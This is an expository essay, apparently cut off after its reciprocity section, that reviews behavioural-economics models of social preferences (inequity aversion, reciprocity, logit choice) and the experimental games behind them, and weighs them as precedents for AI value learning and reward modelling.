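# Social-preference models from behavioural economics as precedents for context-aware value learning

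## Utility, economic games and learning values from choices

Social preferences are preferences that depend on other people's payoffs, intentions or standing. Behavioural economists, who test economic models against the choices people make in experiments, have modelled these preferences mathematically for about three decades. Some models represent a dislike of unequal outcomes, and others represent a wish to repay kindness and unkindness. Related models cover the influence of group identity and the expectations against which people judge gains and losses.

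A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour, then acts or advises on that inference. Many value learners start from a model of human choice much like the one behavioural economists found too simple. The economists' revised models are therefore a precedent for context-aware value learning, in which the inferred values may depend on features of the situation. Their usefulness as a precedent depends on how well they predict choices outside the experiments that inspired them.

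### From choices to utilities

A utility function assigns each option a number so that a person's choices, apart from noise, favour the option with the higher number. Economists usually infer these numbers from what people choose, and call the result revealed preferences.

Suppose a woman faces the same choice a hundred times. She can keep 10 dollars and leave a stranger with nothing, or she and the stranger can get 8 dollars each. She shares in 73 rounds. If her utility were only her own money, keeping would be worth 10 and sharing 8, and random slips alone should not make her share more than half the time, so her utility must include something else. The simplest candidate is her own money plus *w* times the stranger's money, with *w* unknown. Sharing is then worth 8 + 8*w* and keeping is worth 10, so sharing is worth 8*w* − 2 more than keeping.

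Getting from a difference in utility to a frequency of 73 percent takes a model of choice noise, the random part of choice. The usual one is the logit rule, which makes better options more likely but not certain:

P(share) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × [U(share) − U(keep)]))

Here *k* measures how sharply choices respond to utility. At *k* = 0 she picks at random, and when *k* is large she picks the better option almost every time. With more than two options, the probability that she picks each one is proportional to exp(*k* × U), where U is that option's utility.

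Sharing 73 percent of the time requires *k* × (8*w* − 2) to be about 1. A weight of 0.375 with *k* = 1 fits, but so does a weight of 0.5 with *k* = 0.5, which describes a more generous but more erratic person. A second decision can separate the two. Suppose sharing would leave her with 6 and the stranger with 8, against the same 10 and nothing. If she shares half the time, the options must be equally good to her, so 6 + 8*w* = 10, which gives *w* = 0.5 and, from the first decision, *k* = 0.5. The less generous candidate would have shared only 27 percent of the time. The fitted function can then predict new choices. If she is offered 9 for herself and 4 for the stranger, against 10 and nothing, she should share about 62 percent of the time.

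*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets out a derivation of the logit rule. Each option's utility receives a random shock, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice frequencies follow the logit rule exactly. For pairs of options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Gaussian shocks give the closely related probit model. AI researchers often call the logit rule Boltzmann rationality.

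The rule is convenient, but it assumes that adding a third option to the menu never changes the relative odds of choosing the first two. Few people would accept this assumption, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, if asked. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) object that it reduces all human preferences to one universal utility function. They instead study a probit model with correlated shocks, and prove that it can be learned efficiently from data in which people pick the best of three options.

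### Five games

Economists collect such choices with small games that people play for real money, typically once and without learning who the other player is. In their review of the field, *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) explain that these precautions rule out hopes of future favours and worries about reputation, so a player who gives up money must have some other reason. They concede that the precautions also remove parts of real social life.

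In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no move. A selfish dictator keeps everything, but in experiments the average gift is typically around 20 percent of the money.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer the smallest amount possible. Many real responders, however, give up money by rejecting lopsided offers. Proposers often anticipate this, and Fehr and Charness report that responders end up with roughly 40 percent of the sum.

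In the trust game, an investor sends part of an endowment to a trustee, and the experimenter multiplies the transfer, usually by three. The trustee then decides how much to send back. If both players are selfish, the trustee will return nothing, so the investor sends nothing. *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* (Bartoš and Levely, 2023) cites a worldwide meta-analysis in which investors sent 50 percent of their endowment on average and trustees returned about 37 percent of what they received. When the transfer is tripled, a 37 percent return gives the investor about 1.11 times the amount sent, a small profit.

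In the public-good game, each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor larger than one but smaller than the number of players and divides it equally among them. With four players and a doubled pot, each dollar contributed returns two dollars to the group, of which the contributor gets fifty cents. A selfish player contributes nothing, although everyone would do better if everyone contributed everything. Real groups contribute something in between, and their contributions decline over repeated rounds. Bartoš and Levely attribute the decline to people who cooperate as long as others do, but aim to give slightly less than the group average.

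In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the second mover sees the first mover's choice before deciding. Mutual cooperation pays both of them more than mutual defection, but the second mover always earns more by defecting. A selfish second mover therefore defects whatever the first mover does, and a first mover who expects this defects too. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, had 96 students in Zürich decide in both roles. As first movers, 56 percent cooperated. As second movers, 38 percent copied the first mover's choice, 47 percent always defected, 9 percent always cooperated, and 6 percent did the opposite of the first mover. Maximising one's own expected payoff accounted for the choices of only about 28 percent of the students, well below the 47 percent who always defected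 as second movers, because a student's first move also had to fit what that student expected of others.

Fehr and Charness report that when several responders compete to accept one proposer's offer, proposers make far more unequal offers and responders reject such offers far less often. Behaviour in one game therefore doesn't show that most people are simply nice, and labelling a person "generous" or "selfish" on the basis of one game does little to predict what they will do in the next.

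### Adding an argument to the utility function

Economists responded by keeping the individual who maximises a utility function and changing what the function depends on. If π*ᵢ* is a player's own payoff and π*ⱼ* another player's, a selfish utility has the form U(π*ᵢ*) and a social one the form U(π*ᵢ*, π*ⱼ*). Other models add further arguments: how kind the other player's choice was, the norms for the person's social category, or a reference point that separates gains from losses.

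Including another person's payoff in a utility function can explain much of the apparent inconsistency in people's choices. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had people play eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in their payoffs. Suppose a second mover puts weight ρ on the first mover's payoff and 1 − ρ on her own. If both cooperate, each gets 500 points; if she defects after the first mover cooperates, she gets 600 and the first mover gets 90. Cooperating is better for her when 500 exceeds 600(1 − ρ) + 90ρ, which requires ρ to be above 0.20. If defecting earns her 800 instead, the threshold rises to 0.42. A person whose weight is 0.3 in both games will therefore cooperate in the first and defect in the second. Between these two games, the share of conditional cooperators, who cooperate if and only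 if the first mover does, fell from 37.8 to 28.0 percent among students at Nottingham. Over all eight games, more than 70 percent of the players changed strategy at least once.

However, selfish players who make mistakes would produce the same pattern, because people make mistakes less often when those mistakes would reduce their own payoff more. To tell the explanations apart, Baader and colleagues ran a further experiment in which 97 second movers each faced 64 games, enough choices to estimate a social weight and a noise level for each person separately. They could fit the model to 72 percent of the second movers. Of all second movers, 66 percent had a significantly positive weight on the other player's payoff, which is fairly strong evidence that noise alone does not explain the pattern. But these estimates required 64 decisions per person, and few value learners have that many well-designed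 choices from any one person.

### What a value learner does

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, where researchers try to recover people's objectives from data, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as possible, and engineers typically take the reward function as given. When nobody can write down a reward function that captures what people want, engineers have to infer one from data, as economists do.

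Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to learn values from choices. The learner observes an expert, say a driver in traffic, assumes that the driver's actions are optimal or nearly so under some unknown reward function, and searches for a function that would make a program behave the same way. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Researchers therefore add criteria to choose among them. One popular criterion favours behaviour that is as random as the reward allows. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that this version yields the same choice rule as the economists' model with Gumbel shocks.

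Reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network gives each response a score, and training adjusts the network to make the human picks as probable as possible under the logit rule, with score differences replacing utility differences. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change any predicted choice.

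Where does context come in? Context-free utility depends only on what the person receives, and not on other people, history, group or expectations. A value learner assumes it whenever its reward function has no place for those things. Reward models are a mixed case, because the score depends on the prompt as well as the response, but often not on who is judging or what that person expected. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that the judgments behind reward models are specific to a task, such as how well a response follows instructions. They consider such models reasonable within a narrow task and unlikely to generalise beyond it. (They also doubt that preferences are the right target for AI systems in the first place, which is a separate dispute.)

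Leaving out context does more harm than adding a little noise, because a learner can infer a preference that the person never has. For example, a player might share 90 percent of the time with partners who treated her well and 10 percent of the time with partners who treated her badly, and meet both equally often. A learner without access to the history would see her share in half of all rounds and infer that she is indifferent, although she has a clear preference in every round. *AllotNet* (2026), which models judgments about how to allocate humanitarian aid, cites a general result: when preferences depend on context that the model does not observe, standard preference learning ranks options as a Borda count would, with the hidden contexts as voters. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option points for every alternative it beats on each ballot. The winner can be an option that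 harms a minority, and a single reward fitted to judgments from many cultures could amount to a rule that none of them holds.

### Three tests of a fitted model

Adding context to a utility function makes it more flexible, and so easier to fit to observed choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence fits the purchases perfectly but is useless for predicting the next one. Models should therefore be judged on out-of-sample prediction, which means predicting choices that weren't used to fit them. Out-of-sample prediction has roughly three levels of difficulty.

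The easiest test is to predict new choices in the same task. The 62 percent forecast for the woman with the 10 dollars was one example, and checking a reward model on comparisons held out from training is another. A model can pass by learning patterns specific to the task, so passing is weak evidence that it has captured anything about a person that holds in other situations.

A harder test is to predict the same person's choices in a different game. If a weight estimated from someone's gifts in a dictator game describes that person, it should help predict how much they return in a trust game, where the other player has already done something kind. Any motive that affects choices in the trust game but not in the dictator game will cause prediction errors.

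The hardest test changes the population or the kind of decision, for instance from students dividing ten dollars to employees judging a wage cut. Deployed value learners routinely face such changes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that the common remedy of training a separate reward model for each known type of person fails when new annotators hold preferences absent from the training data, or when culture and expertise shift over time. Fixed models then get worse until someone collects new data and retrains them.

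The ranking is not strict, because average behaviour can generalise better than individual behaviour. Baader and colleagues ran their eight versions of the same game with online workers as well as students. In both groups, conditional cooperation was rarer when defecting paid more, and more common when defecting hurt the first mover more, although several of these differences were statistically uncertain among the online workers. Most individuals in both groups, however, changed strategy between versions.

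## Inequity aversion: the Fehr–Schmidt model

By the late 1990s, economists had confusing experimental results. People gave up money in the ultimatum game rather than accept a lopsided split, but in experimental markets people from the same countries accepted splits in which one side took everything. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* that a single utility function could explain both results, as long as some people care about fairness and others do not.

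### Envy and guilt

Inequity aversion is a dislike of receiving less than others and of receiving more. With two players, Fehr and Schmidt write player *i*'s utility as

U*ᵢ* = π*ᵢ* − α*ᵢ* × max(π*ⱼ* − π*ᵢ*, 0) − β*ᵢ* × max(π*ᵢ* − π*ⱼ*, 0)

where π*ᵢ* and π*ⱼ* are again the two players' payoffs. The weight α applies when the player is behind, and economists often call it envy. The weight β applies when the player is ahead, and they call it guilt. Take someone with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Having 12 pounds against another person's 8 is worth 12 − 0.25 × 4 = 11 to her, and having 8 against the other's 12 is worth 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 6.

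Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount, and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. A person with β = 0.5 doesn't mind whether she keeps a pound or hands it to someone poorer, since the transfer costs her one pound and shrinks her lead by two. A person with β = 1 would be willing to burn a pound to shrink her lead by one, which they find implausible. They believe that some people enjoy being ahead (a negative β), but argue that such people hardly affect the outcomes of the games they study. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 who is behind would pay a pound to make the other player lose 1.25 pounds.

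With *n* players, each person compares herself with every other player in turn:

U*ᵢ* = π*ᵢ* − [α*ᵢ* / (*n* − 1)] × Σ max(π*ⱼ* − π*ᵢ*, 0) − [β*ᵢ* / (*n* − 1)] × Σ max(π*ᵢ* − π*ⱼ*, 0)

Both sums run over all the other players. Dividing by *n* − 1 keeps inequality from mattering more just because the group is larger. Players care only about gaps between themselves and others, not about gaps among the others. In a laboratory, where strangers get their roles at random, it is natural to assume that people compare themselves with everyone in the game and treat equality as the benchmark. Outside the laboratory, finding the comparison group takes evidence. Fehr and Schmidt cite evidence that workers in non-unionised firms compare their pay only with that of colleagues in the same firm. A value learner that used the formula would need to learn whom each person compares herself with.

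*ERC* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2000) presents a rival, usually known as the Bolton–Ockenfels model. A player's utility is *vᵢ*(π*ᵢ*, σ*ᵢ*), where π*ᵢ* is her own payoff and σ*ᵢ* is her share of the group's total payoff. For any given own payoff, *v* is highest when her share is exactly 1/*n*, which means she receives the group average. Suppose three people receive 15, 10 and 5 pounds. The person with 10 already has the average, so in this model she would be no happier if all three had 10. In the Fehr–Schmidt model she dislikes both being behind one person and being ahead of the other, so she would prefer equality.

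The difference matters when people can punish each other. If one of four players contributes nothing to a public good, the other three end up below the group average. Fehr and Schmidt point out that, in the Bolton–Ockenfels model, a contributor could get closer to the average by fining anyone, including another contributor. In experiments, contributors mostly punish non-contributors.

### Dividing twenty pounds

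Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game offers *s* pounds out of 20. If *s* is below 10, a responder who accepts will be 20 − 2*s* pounds behind, so accepting is worth *s* − α(20 − 2*s*). Rejecting is worth 0. The responder therefore rejects when *s* is less than α(20 − 2*s*), which rearranges to

*s* < 20α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5 the threshold is 5 pounds. An offer of 4 is worth 4 − 0.5 × 12 = −2, so she rejects it, while an offer of 6 is worth 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2. The threshold rises with α but never reaches 10, so nobody rejects an equal split.

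A proposer with β above 0.5 offers 10 pounds because she prefers equality. One with a lower β would like to keep more, but has to guess what the responder will accept. To work out her best offer, Fehr and Schmidt needed a mix of types in the population. They chose this one to match the results of earlier ultimatum experiments:

| Share of people | α | β | Lowest acceptable offer out of £20 |
|---|---|---|---|
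| 30% | 0 | 0 | any offer |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | £5.00 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | £6.67 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | £8.89 |

A completely selfish proposer who knows this mix earns the most on average by offering a third of the money. If she offers 5 pounds, 60 percent of responders accept and she earns 9 pounds on average. If she offers 6.67, 90 percent accept and she earns 12. If she offers 8.89, everyone accepts, but she earns only 11.11. An observer who saw only her best offer could easily mistake her for a mildly generous person.

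Guilt matters more in a public-good game. Suppose two players have 20 pounds each, and every pound contributed gives each player 0.70 pounds. If both contribute everything, each ends up with 28 pounds. If only one does, the contributor ends up with 14 and the free rider with 34. For a player who expects her partner to contribute, contributing is worth 28 and keeping her money is worth 34 − 20β, so she contributes only if β exceeds 0.3. If she expects her partner to keep everything, contributing is worth 14 − 20α and keeping is worth 20, so she keeps her money whatever her α. A player with β above 0.3 is therefore a conditional cooperator, whose choice depends on her beliefs about her partner as well as her preferences.

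In larger groups, a few selfish players can prevent cooperation. In a typical experiment with four players, where each pound contributed returns 0.50 to every player, a single player with β below 0.5 can make zero contributions the only equilibrium, the only outcome in which nobody gains by changing their choice alone. Across the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 percent of players contributed nothing in the final round. If players can pay to fine one another, however, envy supports cooperation. An envious contributor will pay to reduce a free rider's earnings to her own level, and selfish players who expect this contribute to avoid the fine. When Fehr and Gächter allowed such fines in an experiment, roughly 80 percent of players contributed everything in the final round.

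The model does not fit behaviour in the dictator game. Each pound given away, up to the equal split, changes the dictator's utility by the same amount, 2β − 1, so the model predicts that she will give either nothing or exactly half. In one well-known experiment, about 60 percent of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest letting guilt rise nonlinearly, which would allow intermediate gifts but require an extra parameter.

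### Why competitive markets look selfish

In a variant with two proposers, both bid for the agreement of one responder, who can accept or reject only the higher bid. If the higher bid is 15 pounds, the losing proposer would get nothing and trail both of the others. Bidding 15.10 would earn her 4.90, narrow the gap to the responder and put her ahead of her rival, so she should do it whatever her α and β. Her rival faces the same incentive, and the bidding continues until the responder gets all 20 pounds. When Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues ran a nine-proposer version in four countries, the responders were getting practically everything after five or six rounds.

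Competition among responders works in a similar way, but less reliably. A responder who hates unequal splits might refuse a tiny offer if her refusal could leave everyone with zero, but refusing achieves nothing if someone else will accept. Fehr and Schmidt prove that one responder with α = 0 is enough to drive the offer to zero, as long as the proposer is not extremely averse to being ahead. In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière with five responders, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept nothing by the last of five rounds.

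Fairness therefore affects outcomes when a single person can reduce the inequality. Fehr and Schmidt expected it to matter more in labour markets than in most markets for goods, because a badly paid worker can respond by working less hard. A value learner trained only on auction data could model people as selfish, and then predict badly when the same people negotiate in pairs.

### Was the calibration a prediction?

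The result for competing proposers holds for any α and β. The results for public goods and competing responders depend on the mix of types, so Fehr and Schmidt checked whether the mix they had matched to ultimatum data also fit the results of those games. The chance that at least one of five responders has α = 0 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, not far from the 71 percent who accepted zero. They calculated that 61 percent of randomly drawn groups of four could sustain full cooperation in the public-good game with fines. They called the test "rather crude" in 1999, but in a later survey they wrote that the model gave "quantitatively accurate predictions" across many games.

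Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, quoted both descriptions and argued that only the modest one was justified. A proposer who offers half reveals only that her β is at least 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt gave all such people a β of 0.6, but Shaked showed that other values that also fit the ultimatum data would change the model's predictions substantially. With a β of 0.59, nobody would be willing to use fines to enforce contributions in the public-good game, so the model could not explain the cooperation there. With a β of 0.84, many proposers facing competing responders would prefer to share, and the predicted chance of a selfish-looking outcome would drop from 83 to 50 percent.

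Shaked also objected that the data could not show whether envious people are also the guilty ones, since Fehr and Schmidt did not have the same individuals' choices in both roles. They assumed that envy and guilt were perfectly correlated, and the calculation for the game with fines depended on that assumption. For the public goods game without fines, the mix of preferences implied that at least 97 percent of players would contribute nothing, well above the 73 percent who did. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, later used the literature on inequity aversion as a case study to argue that experimental economists should tighten their standards.

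Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied to Binmore and Shaked's critique while it was still in press. They said they had never claimed that ultimatum data identified a unique mix of types, only that one mix could be consistent with several games. Binmore and Shaked had also accused them of changing the mix to suit new data, because their later papers on contracts used only two types, with 60 percent of people selfish and 40 percent having α = 2 and β = 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt answered that four types made those games too laborious to solve, and that they had kept the two-type mix fixed across three different contract games. In one of these games, the mix predicted average effort closely (5.4, against 5.2 in the experiment) but underestimated the average bonus (6.2, against 10.4). They acknowledged that it predicted individual behaviour less well.

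Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain behaviour by social norms that people bring into the laboratory and that a game's framing triggers. Fehr and Schmidt argued that, without a theory of which norm applies when, this account could fit almost any result. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked maintained that nobody had refuted any factual claim in their critique.

Shaked is right about what the 1999 exercise can support. The ultimatum data were consistent with any top value of β from 0.5 upwards, and fitting the other games required one between 0.6 and about 0.83, so the choice of 0.6 was not independent of the games it was supposed to predict. The exercise therefore showed that one mix of types could roughly fit several games, not that it could predict them out of sample. The selfish model cannot fit them even roughly, since it fails in both the ultimatum game and the public-good game with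 fines. Fehr and Schmidt had also suggested the harder test of predicting the same person's choices across games, which Blanco, Engelmann and Normann later carried out.

In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) had a representative sample of Dutch adults divide 10 euros. They fitted a version of the model with curved penalties to the choices of 377 proposers and 335 responders in the ultimatum game, then used it to predict the gifts of 260 other people in the dictator game. The predicted distribution of gifts was very close to the real one. The model therefore transferred between games, but only for the distribution of choices in a population, and this required more than the 1999 formula. The researchers had also asked proposers how likely they thought responders were to accept each offer, and the model predicted much better with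 these answers than when it assumed that everyone's expectations were accurate. Young, highly educated people outside the labour market were the most selfish group in the study, so estimates from students probably understate inequity aversion in the wider population.

### Efficiency and the worst-off

Someone who gives money to a poorer person may dislike inequality, but she may also want to help whoever has least, or to increase the total when the recipient gains more than she gives up. Economists call a wish to raise the lowest payoff a maximin preference, and "efficiency" here usually means the sum of everyone's payoffs. *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) reports experiments designed to separate these motives. Economics students in Berlin chose one of three ways to divide money among three people.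 The person choosing usually received the same amount in each.

In some of the choices, a middle earner decided how much to take from a rich person to give to a poor one, and the Fehr–Schmidt and Bolton–Ockenfels models predicted different divisions. In one pair of treatments, the division with the larger total was the Fehr–Schmidt prediction in one treatment and the Bolton–Ockenfels prediction in the other. Across the pair, 60 percent of students chose the division that the Fehr–Schmidt model predicts and 23 percent chose the one that the Bolton–Ockenfels model predicts. But the Fehr–Schmidt division was also always the best one for the poorest person. Efficiency also mattered, since 84 percent chose the most equal division when it had the largest total, but only 37 percent did when it had the smallest.

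Results from the "envy games" fit the Fehr–Schmidt model less well. In these games, a middle earner could reduce inequality only by leaving both the rich person and the poor person with less, with the rich person losing more than the poor person. In one version, this option also paid the chooser the most, so the model predicts that everyone, selfish or not, would choose it. Only one in six did, while more than three quarters gave up 22 percent of their own payoff to choose the division that was best for the other two.

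Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, suspected that the Berlin results had a lot to do with economics students, who choose a subject in which they soon learn that efficiency is desirable. They repeated two of the treatments with other groups. In the treatment they considered cleanest, the chooser always receives 4 and is always the worst off, so helping the poorest cannot be a motive. The other two people receive 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7:

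| Group | 14 and 5 (largest total) | 11 and 6 | 8 and 7 (most equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Berlin (Engelmann and Strobel) | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| Economics students, Munich | 58% | 15% | 28% |
| Other students, Munich | 25% | 20% | 54% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 54% | 16% | 31% |
| Law and medical students and bank employees, Zurich | 33% | 15% | 52% |

The pattern held in both cities. Women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to choose the most equal division, while political attitudes made almost no difference. Fehr and colleagues also argued that efficiency has little influence once players have conflicting interests and can affect each other's payoffs. In the ultimatum game, a responder who wanted the largest total payoff would accept every offer, but many responders reject some offers.

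Their reply weakens the claim that efficiency usually beats equality, but it doesn't show that the original model is right. A quarter to a third of the non-economists still chose the largest total, which no version of inequity aversion explains in this treatment. Fehr and colleagues also concede that the model fits the envy games only if it uses curved penalties and drops the assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt. The balance of motives seems to depend heavily on the group studied, so weights fitted to one group may not work for another.

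### What the weights turned out to be

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) gathered 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. The averages, which give more weight to more precise estimates, were 0.467 for α (95 percent interval 0.302 to 0.642) and 0.331 for β (0.266 to 0.396). Correcting for possible publication bias changed these to 0.340 and 0.400, making β the larger, although Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of such bias.

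On average, people dislike inequality in both directions, but the average weights are a poor guide to behaviour because the model has sharp thresholds. The model predicts that someone with a β of 0.331 will give nothing in the dictator game, where most people give something. The estimates also vary widely. Those of α ranged from −0.46 to 4.5, and 57 of 145 were zero or negative, as were 21 of 144 estimates of β. Many of these estimates are averages for a whole study, so the counts are not shares of people. Where a study reported both weights, α was larger than β in only 57 of 140 cases, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This counts against the assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt, and against the perfect correlation in the 1999 calibration.

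Asking people how they feel gives different results. In *Estimating Social Preferences Using Stated Satisfaction* (Diaz, Houser and colleagues, 2021), people rated how satisfied they would be to receive 20 dollars while someone else received between 10 and 30. For 86 percent, envy was at least as strong as guilt, and 65 percent also gave their highest rating to equality. Because the ratings did not affect anyone's pay, they don't show what people would give up for the outcomes they say they like.

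Among estimates based on choices, much of the spread comes from the type of task. Nunnari and Pozzi found an average α of 0.63 in games where other players' actions also affected the outcome, but only 0.12 in tasks where one person chose a division alone. The average β was lower in games (0.11) than in individual choices (0.31). With 20 pounds to divide, a responder with an α of 0.63 rejects anything below 5.58, while one with an α of 0.12 accepts anything above 1.94. A β of 0.31 is just enough for someone to contribute to the public good that returns 0.70 per pound, and a β of 0.11 is not. Nunnari and Pozzi argue that α is higher in games because it also captures reciprocity, since a responder who rejects a low offer may be punishing the person who made it.

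## Reciprocity: when the same payoffs are chosen differently

Punishing a proposer for a low offer is an example of reciprocity, a willingness to pay to help people who were kind and to hurt people who were unkind. A utility function that depends only on payoffs ranks two options the same way however the players came to face them. Reciprocity implies that the ranking can change with what happened before, so economists tested for reciprocity by varying the earlier events while keeping the options fixed.

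### One choice, several histories

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, ran 29 small games with 467 participants, mostly students, in Barcelona and Berkeley. In several games, player B chose between (400, 400) and (750, 375), where the first number is player A's payoff. The second option gives A 350 more units and costs B 25 units, which were worth about 18 cents in Barcelona and 25 cents in Berkeley.

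In some versions, A made no choice. In others, A first chose between a fixed outcome and letting B decide. B chose before learning what A had done, knowing that her choice would count only if A had let her decide.

| What A gave up to let B decide | City | Share of B players who chose (750, 375) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (A had no move) | Barcelona | 48% |
| Nothing (A had no move) | Berkeley | 50% |
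| (725, 0) | Barcelona | 38% |
| (800, 0) | Barcelona | 38% |
| (750, 0) | Berkeley | 39% |
| (550, 550) | Barcelona | 7% |
| (550, 550) | Berkeley | 18% |

A raises B's payoff from 0 to at least 375 by giving up (800, 0). Giving up (550, 550) instead lowers B's payoff by at least 150, and A presumably does it because he hopes to get 750 for himself.

Suppose B puts weight *w* on A's payoff and 1 − *w* on her own. The equal option is then worth 400 to her, and helping is worth 375(1 − *w*) + 750*w*, or 375 + 375*w*. She helps if *w* is above 25/375, about 0.067. If people's weights were fixed, roughly the same share of B players should pass that threshold in every row. But about half seem to pass it when A has no move, and very few do after A has given up (550, 550). Different people played the different versions, but the drop was statistically significant in both cities (p < 0.01). The Fehr–Schmidt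 model fits even worse, because helping costs B money and also puts her behind, so nobody with a positive α should help.

In the middle rows, B players helped A a little less often after a favour than when A had no move, although chance could explain that gap. Over all the two-player games in which B could pay to help A, 44 percent did so when A had no move, 36 percent after A had helped them, and 11 percent after A had hurt them. Charness and Rabin call this pattern "concern withdrawal", meaning that people begin with some concern for a stranger and withdraw it if the stranger behaves selfishly. They also suspect that people feel less responsible for an outcome when someone else contributed to it, which would explain why B players helped less after a favour than when A had no move.

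Favours did seem to matter when helping was free. In another set of games, B chose between (400, 400) and (750, 400). When A had no move, 31 percent chose the equal option, which hurts A and does nothing for B. After A had given up (750, 0), only 6 percent did. This evidence suggests that gratitude makes people less envious but not more willing to give up money to help. Charness and Rabin caution that the 6 percent comes from one session with 36 people. They were also surprised that B players did not use the equal option to punish A for giving up (550, 550). In that game, 33 percent chose it, about as many as when A had no move.

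### Punishing the person, not the split

Charness and Rabin also had B choose between (800, 200) and (0, 0), the same choice a responder faces after a lopsided ultimatum offer. For a Fehr–Schmidt player, the first option is worth 200 − 600α, so anyone with α above one third should prefer that both get nothing. That is 70 percent of people in the mix of types that Fehr and Schmidt matched to ultimatum data. When A had no move, none of the 36 B players chose (0, 0). Nine percent chose it when A had passed up (500, 500) to put B in this position, and 12 percent did when A had passed up (750, 750).

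People punished only when A had made a choice to punish, but they did so much less than in most ultimatum experiments. Charness and Rabin considered whether their presentation hid the fact that A's move was a take-it-or-leave-it offer, then noted that similar experiments had produced more rejections of 80/20 splits.

One of those experiments is the mini-ultimatum game of Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*. The proposer chooses between two offers, one fixed and one that the experimenters vary. An offer of 20 percent looks greedy if the proposer could have offered half, but much less so if the alternative was to offer nothing. A responder who cares only about payoffs should ignore the alternative, because she can no longer get it. Yet rejection rates for identical offers differed systematically with the alternative. Falk and colleagues concluded that economists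 cannot define the utility of an action by its consequences alone.

In a 1995 study, *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, Sally Blount used a random device to generate some of the offers. People were more willing to accept a lopsided split from the device than from a proposer who had chosen it and would profit from it. Inequity aversion predicts no difference, since the payoffs are the same.

Perhaps the clearest demonstration comes from two of Charness and Rabin's three-player games. A could give everyone 800, or let C decide which of the other two would get 1200 and which would get much less. C got 400 whichever player C favoured. In one game the low payoff was 100 if A received it and 200 if B did; in the other game these numbers were reversed. 83 percent of C players gave A the low payoff, whether it was 100 or 200. If they had chosen based only on payoffs, they would have given it to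 A in one game and B in the other.

### A formula for kindness

To put reciprocity into a utility function, economists need a numerical measure of how kind a choice is. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, proposed a measure that depends on what the player could have done instead.

Take A's kindness to B. First fix what A expects B to do, and list the pair of payoffs that would result from each of A's options. Then set aside the inefficient options, those for which some other option is better for one player and no worse for the other. The midpoint between B's highest and lowest payoffs among the remaining options is her "equitable payoff". A's kindness is

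*f*ₐ = (B's payoff − B's equitable payoff) / (B's highest payoff − B's lowest payoff)

where the lowest payoff in the denominator may come from an inefficient option. Kindness runs from −1 to 0.5. If A cannot affect B's payoff, it is 0.

Suppose A gives up (800, 0) and expects B to choose (400, 400). B's payoff could have been 0 or 400, so the equitable payoff is 200 and A's kindness is (400 − 200)/400 = 0.5. If A instead gives up (550, 550) with the same expectation, both players end up worse off, so (550, 550) was the only efficient option. The equitable payoff is then 550 and A's kindness is (400 − 550)/150 = −1.

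B's utility is then

U = π + *f̃*ₐ × (1 + *f*ᵦ)

where π is her own payoff, *f̃*ₐ is how kind she believes A is, and *f*ᵦ is her own kindness to A. When *f̃*ₐ is positive she gains by being kind, and when it is negative she gains by being unkind. The 1 in the formula means that bad treatment lowers her utility even if she takes revenge. Because kindness has fixed limits while money does not, large enough stakes always outweigh it. Rabin expected most people to reject 10 cents out of a dollar but to accept a million dollars out of ten million.

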